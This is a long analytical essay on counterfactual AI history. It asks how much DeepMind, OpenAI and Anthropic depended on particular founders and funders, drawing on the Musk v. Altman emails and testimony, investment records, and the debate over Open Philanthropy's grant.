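AlphaFold 2 was much harder to match. RoseTTAFold, also from Baker's group, followed seven months later but drew on DeepMind's talk. The group's entry in the 2020 contest is better evidence of what it could do before hearing that talk. The entry finished second, far behind AlphaFold 2, even though the group had had two years to learn from the first AlphaFold.

The problem was famous, the training data were public, and several good teams were working on it, so somebody would very probably have solved it. But academic teams had less computing power, so a reasonable estimate is that the solution would have come two to five years later.

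DeepMind's founders also affected what happened after the discovery. DeepMind predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins and released the predictions for free. Hassabis told Fortune that more than three million researchers now use AlphaFold. A drug company with the same program might have kept it private.

### Google's purchase

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Reported prices range from about $500 million to $650 million, the figure in Knowles's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026). DeepMind's Atari program had appeared the month before, which Knowles overlooks in writing that the company had done nothing of note by then.

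Greenstein finds it "difficult to imagine an alternative path" for DeepMind, because AGI research needed money that London's investors would not provide. But Musk had also tried to buy the company, and Facebook had offered more than Google. According to the review on LessWrong, Hassabis turned Facebook down because Zuckerberg seemed to think AI no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hodson reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by making games. It could probably have survived for some years without selling, but it could not easily have got computing power like Google's elsewhere. Hassabis told Fortune that this computing power was his main reason for selling to Google.

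Google kept funding DeepMind, which lost £282 million in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff alone that year. Larry Page, then head of Google, had driven the purchase of DeepMind and sympathised with its aim of building AGI. Someone less interested might have cut the budget or demanded products, so Page deserves part of the credit for AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

Without DeepMind, Google would still have had Hinton, Sutskever and the rest of Google Brain. It would very likely still have developed the transformer, whose inventors worked elsewhere in the company, and its own AI chips, which it began designing for its existing services. Google also had a substitute for some of DeepMind's work. DeepMind said in 2016 that it had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by 40%, but insiders told Hodson that Google had been using algorithms for this long before. Google would probably have been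 about as strong in language, speech and images by 2017, but much weaker in games and biology.

### Hassabis as the subject of a biography

The fullest account of DeepMind is Mallaby (2026), *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and also spoke to rivals and critics, including Sutskever and Suleyman, who had fallen out with Hassabis. The book is valuable evidence about what people at DeepMind wanted and why they made their decisions, but weaker evidence about whether someone else would have done the same.

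Mallaby told UX Magazine that he never doubted whom to put at the centre of a book about AI, because Hassabis was early and was both a leading scientist and an entrepreneur. Since Mallaby chose him for being exceptional, his central place in the book is little evidence about whether he was replaceable. A biography of Phoenix would have put Vicarious at the centre. A biographer also has little reason to follow the researchers in Alberta or Freiburg who might have taken DeepMind's place.

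Greenstein stresses how contingent and improbable this history was. DeepMind nearly failed to find funding, and it might not have survived if a dinner or conference had gone differently. Its own survival was therefore improbable, but the chance that some such lab would succeed also depends on how many groups were trying. If each group has a 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten groups but only 19% with two. The number of serious attempts in 2010 was closer to two than to ten, which supports Greenstein for the early years, but it was growing fast by 2014.

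Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, another co-author of the Atari paper, took over. The lab's later record may show how much it still needed Hassabis as a manager, but not who else would have founded such a lab in 2010.

### Three separate judgements

Without DeepMind, at least one company would still have been pursuing AGI from 2010, because Vicarious was. A lab of the size and standing that DeepMind had by 2014 would probably have taken two to five years longer to appear. Musk and Zuckerberg both tried to buy DeepMind and both invested in Vicarious, so rich people were willing to fund such work once neural networks had begun to succeed. OpenAI's founding date is not a reliable measure of the delay, because its founders were partly reacting to Google's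 ownership of DeepMind. Removing Hassabis alone would have had almost the same effect as removing all three founders. Removing only Legg or Suleyman would more likely have changed the company than prevented it.

Without DeepMind, researchers would have combined reinforcement learning with deep networks only a year or two later, but the field's prominence in the 2010s depended heavily on DeepMind's taste and budget. A company without Hassabis's love of games might not have spent so much on them. His preference also had drawbacks. Mallaby told UX Magazine that Hassabis doubted a program could become intelligent by learning from text alone, and changed his mind only when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. In about 2017 DeepMind also built Gaia, a simulated natural world in which programs were supposed to learn tasks such as picking apples. The programs rarely stumbled on a reward, so they had almost nothing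 to learn from, and the computers of the time weren't powerful enough to make up for it. Without DeepMind, reinforcement learning might have remained a smaller field for three to six years, with some of its best people working on language or robots instead.

The founders look hardest to replace in AI for science. Biologists would have kept applying neural networks to proteins, and would probably have matched AlphaFold 2 by 2025. But few companies would have paid a large team to work for years on a scientific problem with no product in sight, and Hassabis had wanted to use AI for science from the start. Without him, the field would probably have had more small academic projects and fewer large ones, at least until language models brought much more money into AI research.

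## Whether OpenAI needed its particular founders

By 2015 Google owned DeepMind and employed Hinton and Sutskever. OpenAI's founders wanted someone outside Google to build AGI first. Their emails from that year later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, so OpenAI's founding is unusually well documented.

### How the lab came together

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with an email from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman then ran Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

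In June Altman sent Musk a plan for seven to ten researchers to start work in a spare Y Combinator building. Five people would decide how to use the technology: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Altman told Musk that his public support would help with recruiting even if he had no time for the project, and Musk agreed to everything.

Greg Brockman was about to leave the payments company Stripe when he told Altman that he was "thinking about doing an AI thing", and Altman said he was too (courtroom notes by Lopatto and Lawler, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The two then went to a dinner about AGI, where Musk arrived an hour late. Brockman recalled that Musk first asked whether Demis Hassabis was evil (Digitpatrox, *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*). Musk feared that Hassabis would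 control AGI alone, and in February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

Brockman did much of the recruiting. By late November he was sending offers of $175,000 a year plus a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups. Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year.

Sutskever was the most important recruit and the hardest to get. He testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). On 11 December, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and at 12:15 Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. OpenAI announced its launch that afternoon. The next day it raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each and asked them to promise to ignore other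 offers.

### What the founders told the court

Musk testified that he came up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all of the initial funding, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). He traced the idea to an argument with Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. The argument may well explain why Musk agreed to start the lab, but Altman proposed it. Musk's first suggestion for the name was "Freemind" and Altman's was "Axon", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). It isn't clear from the emails who thought of "OpenAI".

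The claim about funding is exaggerated, because Altman also gave money at the start, and OpenAI says other donors eventually gave the nonprofit about twice as much as Musk did (Fortune, 2024).

Musk and Brockman both took credit for recruiting Sutskever. Musk said that Google's founders tried repeatedly to keep him, and that Page never spoke to Musk again. Local News Matters reported Brockman's testimony that Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, until Brockman got a final yes by text message. Musk's question on launch day suggests that he was not the one in touch with Sutskever at the end. But Sutskever testified that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur, so Musk may have made the offer attractive while Brockman got him to accept it.

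Musk also said that OpenAI relied on his connections for computing power. He was right about Nvidia. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang for an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised OpenAI one of the first. The evidence about Microsoft is weaker. Musk testified that only he could get its chief executive, Satya Nadella, to pick up the phone, but Altman negotiated a cheap supply of computing power with the company in September 2016. Musk's main contribution in the emails about that deal was to object to a clause requiring OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products, and Altman said he had already got Microsoft to drop it.

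Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman called Musk a "critical contributor" and said he was still grateful to him. This is somewhat more credible because Altman had an interest in playing down Musk's role.

All four men had something to gain or lose. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and was seeking up to $134 billion in damages, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Altman had an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, and Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion. Sutskever was not a defendant and had left the company, but he still held a stake worth about $7 billion. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever had also accused Altman of a "consistent pattern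 of lying" in a 2023 memo. He therefore had less reason than Brockman to flatter Altman. The 2015 emails are better evidence than any of this testimony because the founders wrote them before they fell out, although the two sides chose which ones to make public.

The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. They answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit (The Decoder (2026)), so the verdict does not settle who was indispensable. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding as the court's own, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

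### The 2017 dispute over control

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had to grow from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The founders doubted that donations could fund this growth for long, so they discussed creating a for-profit company. One proposal gave Musk 51% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew.

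On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, and the for-profit plan was dropped for the time being.

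Musk, by contrast, told the court that the others had gone back on an agreement and wanted as many shares as possible for themselves, Bloomberg reported. Brockman's private journal gives this some support, since in August 2017 he asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. The others may have had both motives.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and Musk agreed that OpenAI could not compete with Google any other way. The others did not accept the plan, and Musk left the board in February. Altman said that Musk's departure raised doubts about whether OpenAI could find money, but that it also improved morale, because Musk had discouraged key researchers by ranking their accomplishments.

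OpenAI succeeded without Musk after early 2018, so it did not need him from then on. This is poor evidence about whether it needed him in 2015, when it had no staff, reputation or results to attract other backers.

In their email of 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman admitted they had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI "while Sam stood his ground". If Altman had left by then, Musk would probably have got the majority he wanted. He might then have used OpenAI's researchers to help Tesla, as he had already done by having Brockman and three colleagues work on self-driving cars for several months.

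### Removing one founder at a time

If Musk had turned Altman down in May 2015, Altman would probably have started a smaller lab attached to Y Combinator. He would still have had a plan and a building, and Brockman would have joined him before long. As late as 20 November, Altman was calling the project "YC AI", and Brockman's offer letters came from Y Combinator's research arm. Musk insisted on an independent organisation and on announcing $1 billion in commitments instead of $100 million, so that the lab would not look hopeless next to Google.

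That lab might not have got Sutskever. He wavered until launch day even though Musk was backing OpenAI, so a weaker offer could easily have lost him. On the other hand, he had texted Brockman that Musk might make the workplace very stressful and would be hard to stop because he was paying for it. Another famous patron would have been hard to find. Altman thought Mark Zuckerberg was unlikely to give because Facebook had its own AI lab, and Musk later told Brockman that he had asked Gates four times without success. There seems to be about a two in three chance that some such lab would have opened by the end of 2016, but perhaps half that chance that it would have matched OpenAI's staff and standing. A comparable lab might have taken one to three years longer.

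Musk had the money and the motive to start a lab without Altman, but the emails contain no sign that he was planning one before Altman wrote to him. In 2017 he told the others that he could start another AI company with a single tweet. He then worked on AI at Tesla and did not found xAI until 2023, after OpenAI had shown what such a lab could do. Brockman wanted to work on AI anyway and might have found Musk through someone else. A delay of one to three years is plausible here too, and the lab would more likely have been a company under Musk's control. Altman also testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed too far ahead.

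Brockman's absence would mainly have hurt OpenAI's recruitment. Altman was running Y Combinator and Musk was running Tesla and SpaceX, so someone else had to work full-time on persuading researchers to take a pay cut. But Altman knew many capable start-up founders and could probably have found another organiser within months. OpenAI might have launched up to a year later, with one or two fewer good researchers.

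If Sutskever alone had refused to join, OpenAI would probably still have opened on the same day. It would still have had John Schulman, Diederik Kingma and Karpathy, all strong researchers, though none had his reputation. The best replacements were hard to recruit. In February 2016 Brockman named Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain and Alex Graves of DeepMind as the top two scientists OpenAI didn't have, and described Graves as a DeepMind loyalist.

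Sutskever's effect on the lab's research direction is less clear than his later fame suggests. In February 2016 he told Musk that large computer clusters were less important than ideas from top people. By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He changed his mind partly because of a program OpenAI was training to play the video game Dota 2. Brockman, who said the project was his own idea, testified that the team doubled the number of processors every week and the program became twice as good each time. Karpathy, by then at Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that computing power might even be sufficient for AGI. Several people were coming to the same view from similar evidence, so OpenAI might have reached it somewhat later without Sutskever.

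### Other labs that could have filled the gap

If none of the four had acted, another organisation might have done much the same work. The GPU figures below are Sutskever's estimates from July 2017, when OpenAI had 600 GPUs and 55 staff.

| Lab | Main aim | Resources | Difference from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | Neural networks at large scale | About 100,000 GPUs | Part of Google |
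| DeepMind | AGI | 5,000 GPUs rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo | Part of Google |
| Facebook AI Research | General AI research | 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs | No AGI mission; part of a large company |
| Vicarious | AGI | Small team, wealthy investors | Brain-inspired vision models |
| Musk's planned Tesla effort | AGI, alongside self-driving cars | Tesla's revenue | Planned only in 2018, and in secret |

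Without OpenAI, deep learning would have lost little at first. Google submitted 83 papers to a leading 2018 conference, while the strongest universities submitted 20 to 30 each. OpenAI was unusual because it was an independent AGI lab that could hire from Google and used the methods that were then succeeding. Vicarious was also independent and aimed to build AGI, but it had chosen a different method. Facebook had the researchers and the computers, and could have become a serious AGI lab if Zuckerberg had wanted one.

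### Whether worries about safety created OpenAI

Some people argue that the AI safety community, the researchers and donors who worried that advanced AI could escape human control, in effect created OpenAI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that a machine much more capable than people could pursue goals disastrous for them. Musk and Altman both read it, and both met Bostrom in 2015. On this account, Musk took AI seriously largely because of Bostrom and his circle, and his worry led him to support a new lab when he became convinced that Hassabis could not be trusted with AGI.

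Safety affected the founders' plans. In June 2015 Altman called it a "first-class requirement", and in October he proposed a safety board that would have to approve the release of anything dangerous. Some prominent members of the safety community welcomed the new lab. The physicist Max Tegmark, who had raised money from Musk for AI safety research, presented OpenAI's creation as good news in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*.

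But *Superintelligence* alone cannot explain Musk's worry, because he had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind in January 2014, months before the book came out. He could have met the same ideas elsewhere, so removing the book is a much smaller change than removing the whole circle that discussed them. Not everyone who worried about safety wanted another lab of this kind. In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that giving AI away openly, as OpenAI was promising to do, could be very dangerous. Sutskever responded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AGI.

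The opposing argument is that a rival to Google would have appeared anyway, because AI was going to be valuable and a market with one leader attracts competitors. Founders of a rival tend to think well of themselves, so they would have found another good reason to start it, such as preventing a monopoly. Musk might have needed a different pitch, or a different billionaire might have funded it. Pay in early 2016 fits this view, because large companies were competing hard for the same researchers. Facebook was already paying $800,000 a year to one engineer whom OpenAI wanted, and Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash.

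This argument is convincing about whether a rival would have appeared, but less so about when. Companies that wanted better products did not need an AGI lab, and a start-up without a cause could not have matched their salaries. In their drafts of OpenAI's announcement, Musk and Altman admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the goal and structure would matter more to the best researchers. Brockman later called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. Worry about Google controlling AGI therefore persuaded researchers to take large pay cuts in 2015, when a new lab would have struggled to recruit them with money alone.

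By early 2018, money was easier to raise. Brockman reported a "very large appetite" among investors, and Altman was talking to four or five large companies about investing for a capped return. These investors were responding to an existing team, so a new group would have had a harder time raising money. Even so, if nobody had worried about safety, a well-funded AGI lab outside Google would probably have appeared between 2017 and 2020. It would more likely have been an ordinary company from the start, with no nonprofit board and no promise to share its research.

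## What the early funders' money changed

Investors were eager to fund OpenAI in 2018, but such investors were much harder to find in 2010. This matters for judging the early funders because the effect of a gift depends on whether the laboratory would have run out of money before finding another funder. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a month, has $6 million left and would need nine months to find a new funder. A gift of $3 million keeps it open. If it already had enough money for two years, the same gift would only postpone its next round of fundraising by three months.

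The terms of funding can also matter. A donor who wants no shares leaves the founders free to run a nonprofit, whereas an investor may want a product, a board seat or the right to sell the company. If someone else would have paid the same amount on different terms, the original funder changed what kind of laboratory was founded, but not when.

### DeepMind's investors

Almost every investor Hassabis approached turned him down, according to Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026). Its writer, an angel investor (someone who puts their own money into very young companies), thinks the refusals were reasonable because DeepMind had no product or revenue. One willing angel, David Gammon, asked the founders to pitch at his home to him, his wife and his three sons. The family voted unanimously to invest, according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*,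 which cites Mallaby's biography. Hassabis told Mallaby that he could not have got DeepMind off the ground without Gammon.

The larger sum came from Peter Thiel, who ran the investment firm Founders Fund. Business Insider reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet him. At a party at Thiel's home, Hassabis talked to him about chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and Thiel invited him back the next day with Legg and Suleyman. In December 2010 Founders Fund paid about $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind.

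Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whose research institute Thiel supported, introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. The introduction probably saved them little time, because Hassabis had already planned how to approach Thiel and Legg knew people in the same circle. Yudkowsky's institute also ran the conference where Hassabis spoke that August. The conference was harder to replace, because few other places in 2010 brought people who wanted to build AGI together with a rich person who might pay for it.

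Mallaby writes that "there was no other capital available" to DeepMind. The price supports his claim. It valued the whole company at only about $5 million, and founders with other offers would hardly have sold half of it at that price. But two other investors might have stepped in. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had made his fortune by 2009, and his investment fund joined DeepMind's next two rounds. Moskovitz was also rich enough, and he later sat on the board of Vicarious, the company most similar to DeepMind. Without Founders Fund, there was perhaps a two in three chance that DeepMind would have started anyway, up to a year later and with less money.

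By 2013 DeepMind's funding was slightly easier to replace. The company was trying to raise $65 million when Founders Fund went back on a promise of $10 million. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Thiel had lost interest by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind nearly missed its payroll before Hassabis found another investor at the last moment. Hodson reports that the company had plenty of cash before Google bought it, but he may be describing the months after this round closed.

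Tallinn's fund ended up with about 1% of DeepMind, and Musk put in $5 million. Other investors could probably have supplied the money by then. Tallinn was also a director, according to his biography for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020*, but neither man's stake was large enough to stop the sale to Google.

The refusals may have changed more than either of these investments did. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was "fed up with scrambling around" for money, which made Google's approach attractive. A funder willing to pay for years of research without a product might have kept DeepMind independent. Musk and Altman would then have had less reason to start a rival to Google.

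### OpenAI's donors and Microsoft

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that Musk, Altman, Thiel and several other backers had committed $1 billion. Musk had promised Altman that he would cover whatever the others did not give, so Bloomberg describes the pledge as his. He made quarterly donations and paid the rent on an office building. In 2023 he wrote that he had donated $100 million, but under questioning in 2026 he said it was $38 million. If other donors gave about twice as much, as OpenAI says, the nonprofit received around $115 million, roughly a ninth of the pledge.

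The $1 billion pledge was useful even though the donors never paid most of it, mainly because it reassured recruits who were giving up higher pay elsewhere. At launch, ten researchers on the improved salary of $275,000 would have cost less than $3 million a year, which Altman and his friends could have found without Musk.

Musk's actual payments became more important as the laboratory grew. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent around $32 million in all. At that rate, Musk's $38 million would last about 14 months. If Musk had lent only his name, OpenAI would probably still have opened, but it would have had to look for investors about a year earlier.

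Musk's money also came on unusual terms. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*, he told the court that he had been "a fool" to provide "essentially free funding" for what became an $800 billion company, and that he could have started it as a for-profit. Because he received no shares, OpenAI could spend its first three years as a nonprofit. The arrangement gave him no formal control, but he had leverage because he could stop paying. When he stopped in 2017, the others had to find money elsewhere, and the most likely sources wanted a return.

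In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company that capped investors' returns. That July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, about 26 times what Musk had given. In exchange, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology.

Microsoft was probably replaceable as a source of money. Altman had been talking to four or five large companies in early 2018, and Amazon later put $8 billion into Anthropic. OpenAI might have needed six to 18 months to find another backer on this scale, or it might have settled for several smaller investments. But other backers might not have required an exclusive cloud arrangement. A group of financial investors, with no cloud business to protect, might have left OpenAI free to buy computing power wherever it was cheapest.

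### Open Philanthropy's grant

People have argued more about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI than about the money from Musk or Microsoft. The grant, announced in March 2017, was for $10 million a year for three years. The $30 million total was slightly less than Musk gave and far less than Microsoft gave, but each yearly payment equaled nearly a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for its grant depended more on a partnership with OpenAI than on the money. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage careful study of future policy problems and research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

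Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, advanced the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Vicarious might have fitted too, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to judge. Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This was one reason it made its grant to OpenAI much larger than others in the same area.

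OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the two organisations also had close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties make it hard to treat the decision as a judgement by outsiders.

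Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, but noted that OpenAI had since published more cautious views. That change came too early for the grant to have caused it.

### The dispute over what the grant did

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later defended it in an online discussion. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised money before 2019. Alternatively, the other early donors might have given more.

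His claim about OpenAI starting up is true almost by definition, because OpenAI had been open for 15 months when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. The more serious question is whether it would have succeeded without the grant. One participant pointed out that critics were mostly imagining an OpenAI with less money or worse terms, not a world without OpenAI, and wondered why it would give up a board seat if it had good alternatives. Moskovitz replied that young organisations routinely give board seats to major funders, and that Altman's approach had been more like a friendly invitation than a sales pitch. He agreed that OpenAI would have found a roughly equivalent investment elsewhere, and hoped that the grant had, if anything, slowed AI down.

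Another critic argued that OpenAI might have run out of money before it had a result impressive enough to attract Microsoft. Moskovitz objected that OpenAI did not need a result worth $1 billion. It only needed enough progress to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, and then it could keep going. The critic answered that research at the frontier is less predictable than building products from existing methods, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winner:

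Chance of at least one winner = 1 − 0.99^(number of draws)

On these illustrative numbers, 30 draws give a 26% chance of success. But the effect of the grant depends on how many draws OpenAI could afford without it. If OpenAI had $100 million from other sources, the $30 million grant would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it had $1 billion, it would almost certainly succeed with or without the grant. The critic accepted that the grant would matter little if OpenAI had access to much more money.

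Moskovitz thought the urn was a bad analogy. He had seen Vicarious raise several rounds as a pure research lab by telling a good story and reaching small milestones.

The weakest part of Moskovitz's case is that he counted the original $1 billion pledge as a reserve. Musk's donations stopped within a few months of the grant, so OpenAI could not have relied on him to replace it. But Brockman found plenty of investor interest by early 2018, which supports Moskovitz's main point. The $30 million grant covered about 11 months at 2017 spending levels, and less time as OpenAI grew. Without it, OpenAI would most plausibly have turned to investors up to a year earlier, with perhaps a 5% chance of a serious setback.

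In January 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky whether some grants might do harm (*Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*). Karnofsky agreed that faster progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. The transcript is garbled where he judges the grant to OpenAI, but he seems to have ranked it as neither one of Open Philanthropy's best nor one of its worst. By then he was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, so he had personal reasons to think well of some AGI labs and perhaps less well of OpenAI.

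Other critics object less to the money than to the endorsement it carried. They argue that Open Philanthropy's approval discouraged people who worried about AI risk from denouncing OpenAI, and made them more willing to work there. One defender of the grant agreed that such staff mattered far more than the $30 million, and guessed that they had sped AI up by six months to three years. But he or she thought most of them would have joined anyway. Some critics also suspect that Altman traded the board seat for silence. This doesn't fit well with Open Philanthropy's account, in which OpenAI asked only for safety funding and Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership.

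The critics' other main argument is that the board seat failed when it was needed. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and she lost her seat. A defender replied that forecasters had thought Altman might well not return, so nobody could have known in 2017 that the seat would prove too weak. That is a fair defence of the decision, but the seat still did not restrain OpenAI as some people had hoped.

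Supporters of the grant also pointed to OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on alignment over four years. One critic noted that if computing power kept growing 4.2-fold a year, that 20% would be less than a tenth of 1% of the 2027 amount. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team responsible. Karnofsky may have had more influence in private during his four years on the board, but Moskovitz himself said it is difficult to establish what one director changed.

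### Anthropic's first two rounds

Anthropic raised money much more easily than DeepMind had, partly because its founders had already built GPT-3. Anthropic (2021) announced in May that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn. Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, also invested. Schmidt told Kantrowitz, in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that he had essentially no data and was betting on Amodei as a person. He expected "a very interesting research lab".

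Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic partly because they worried about AI, but Schmidt's involvement suggests that the company could have raised money from others. GPT-3 had shown a year earlier what large language models could do. Without Tallinn, Anthropic would probably have raised a similar amount within about six months, although a conventional lead investor might have pressed it to sell a product sooner.

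The money from the next round would have been harder to replace. In April 2022 Anthropic, then a team of about 40 people, announced that it had raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Kantrowitz reports that $500 million of FTX's money bought 13.56% of the company, which implies a value of about $3.7 billion, over 700 times DeepMind's in 2010. Two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. The round therefore depended heavily on one group of people, and the high price they paid is poor evidence that anyone else would have paid as much.

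Thirteen months later, in May 2023, Anthropic raised $450 million from more conventional investors, in a round led by the investment firm Spark Capital that included Google. By then ChatGPT had made language models famous. Without FTX, Anthropic might have spent up to a year with only enough money for smaller models. It would probably have survived, since it still had Tallinn and other backers, and technology companies had good reasons to invest in such an experienced team.

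FTX's investment gave it very little control over Anthropic. Amodei told Kantrowitz that Bankman-Fried was interested in safety but showed enough warning signs that Anthropic gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board. Bankman-Fried therefore had no vote at Anthropic when FTX collapsed in November 2022. A large conventional investor might have insisted on voting rights.

### Existence, timing or terms

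The table gives rough judgements for each sum, assuming that the founders and everyone else stayed in place.

| Money | Chance the lab would have failed to start or survive without it | Likely delay otherwise | Effect on terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund to DeepMind, $2.3 million, 2010 | About one in three | Up to a year | Took nearly half the company |
| Musk to OpenAI, $38 million, 2015 to 2017 | About one in ten | A few months | Let it begin as a nonprofit |
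| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, $30 million, 2017 | About one in twenty | Little or none | Board seat; later for-profit turn |
| Microsoft to OpenAI, $1 billion, 2019 | Less than one in ten | 6 to 18 months | Exclusive cloud supplier |
| Tallinn's round for Anthropic, $124 million, 2021 | Less than one in ten | Up to six months | Less pressure to sell products |
| FTX to Anthropic, $500 million, 2022 | Less than one in ten | Up to a year | Large stake without votes |

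Founders Fund's investment, the smallest sum in the table, is the most likely to have decided whether a laboratory existed, because hardly anyone else would invest at the time. Microsoft invested more than 400 times as much, but it did so when several companies were interested. Musk's row covers only his money, not his reputation or his help with recruiting.

Later funders mostly affected timing and terms, and their influence on terms tended not to last. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said he invested to "displace money that doesn't care". He put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI toward safety, but he now thinks the plan failed. One reason may be the rising cost of AI, since an investor who cares about safety can displace others only while a laboratory needs no more money than that investor can give.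 The round Tallinn led was less than 1% of the nearly $20 billion that Anthropic had raised by mid-2025.

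## Whether scaling language models depended on OpenAI

By the summer of 2019 Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, which spent part of the money on training a single neural network to predict text. In May 2020 OpenAI announced the result, GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Google had far more computers and employed the inventors of the network design that GPT-3 used, yet it had built nothing similar. The case for OpenAI's importance rests largely on that fact, so its strength depends on how close Google and others were and why they had not gone further.

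### The bet on predicting text

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a passage. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Researchers measure its mistakes with a number called the loss:

Loss = average of −log(probability given to the word that actually came next)

Training lowers a language model's average loss over the words it predicts. The loss for a word is 0.69 if the model gives the correct word a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it gives one tenth.

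To predict all kinds of text well, a language model must learn a good deal that is useful for other purposes. For example, completing "The capital of Peru is" takes a fact, and completing "17 plus 25 equals" takes arithmetic. The method also needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the right answers. Fei-Fei Li's team had spent years getting people to label photographs, whereas a language model can learn from any page on the internet.

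OpenAI was betting both that the loss would keep falling as models grew and that a lower loss would bring abilities people could use without training the model separately for each task. Many researchers believed the first but doubted the second.

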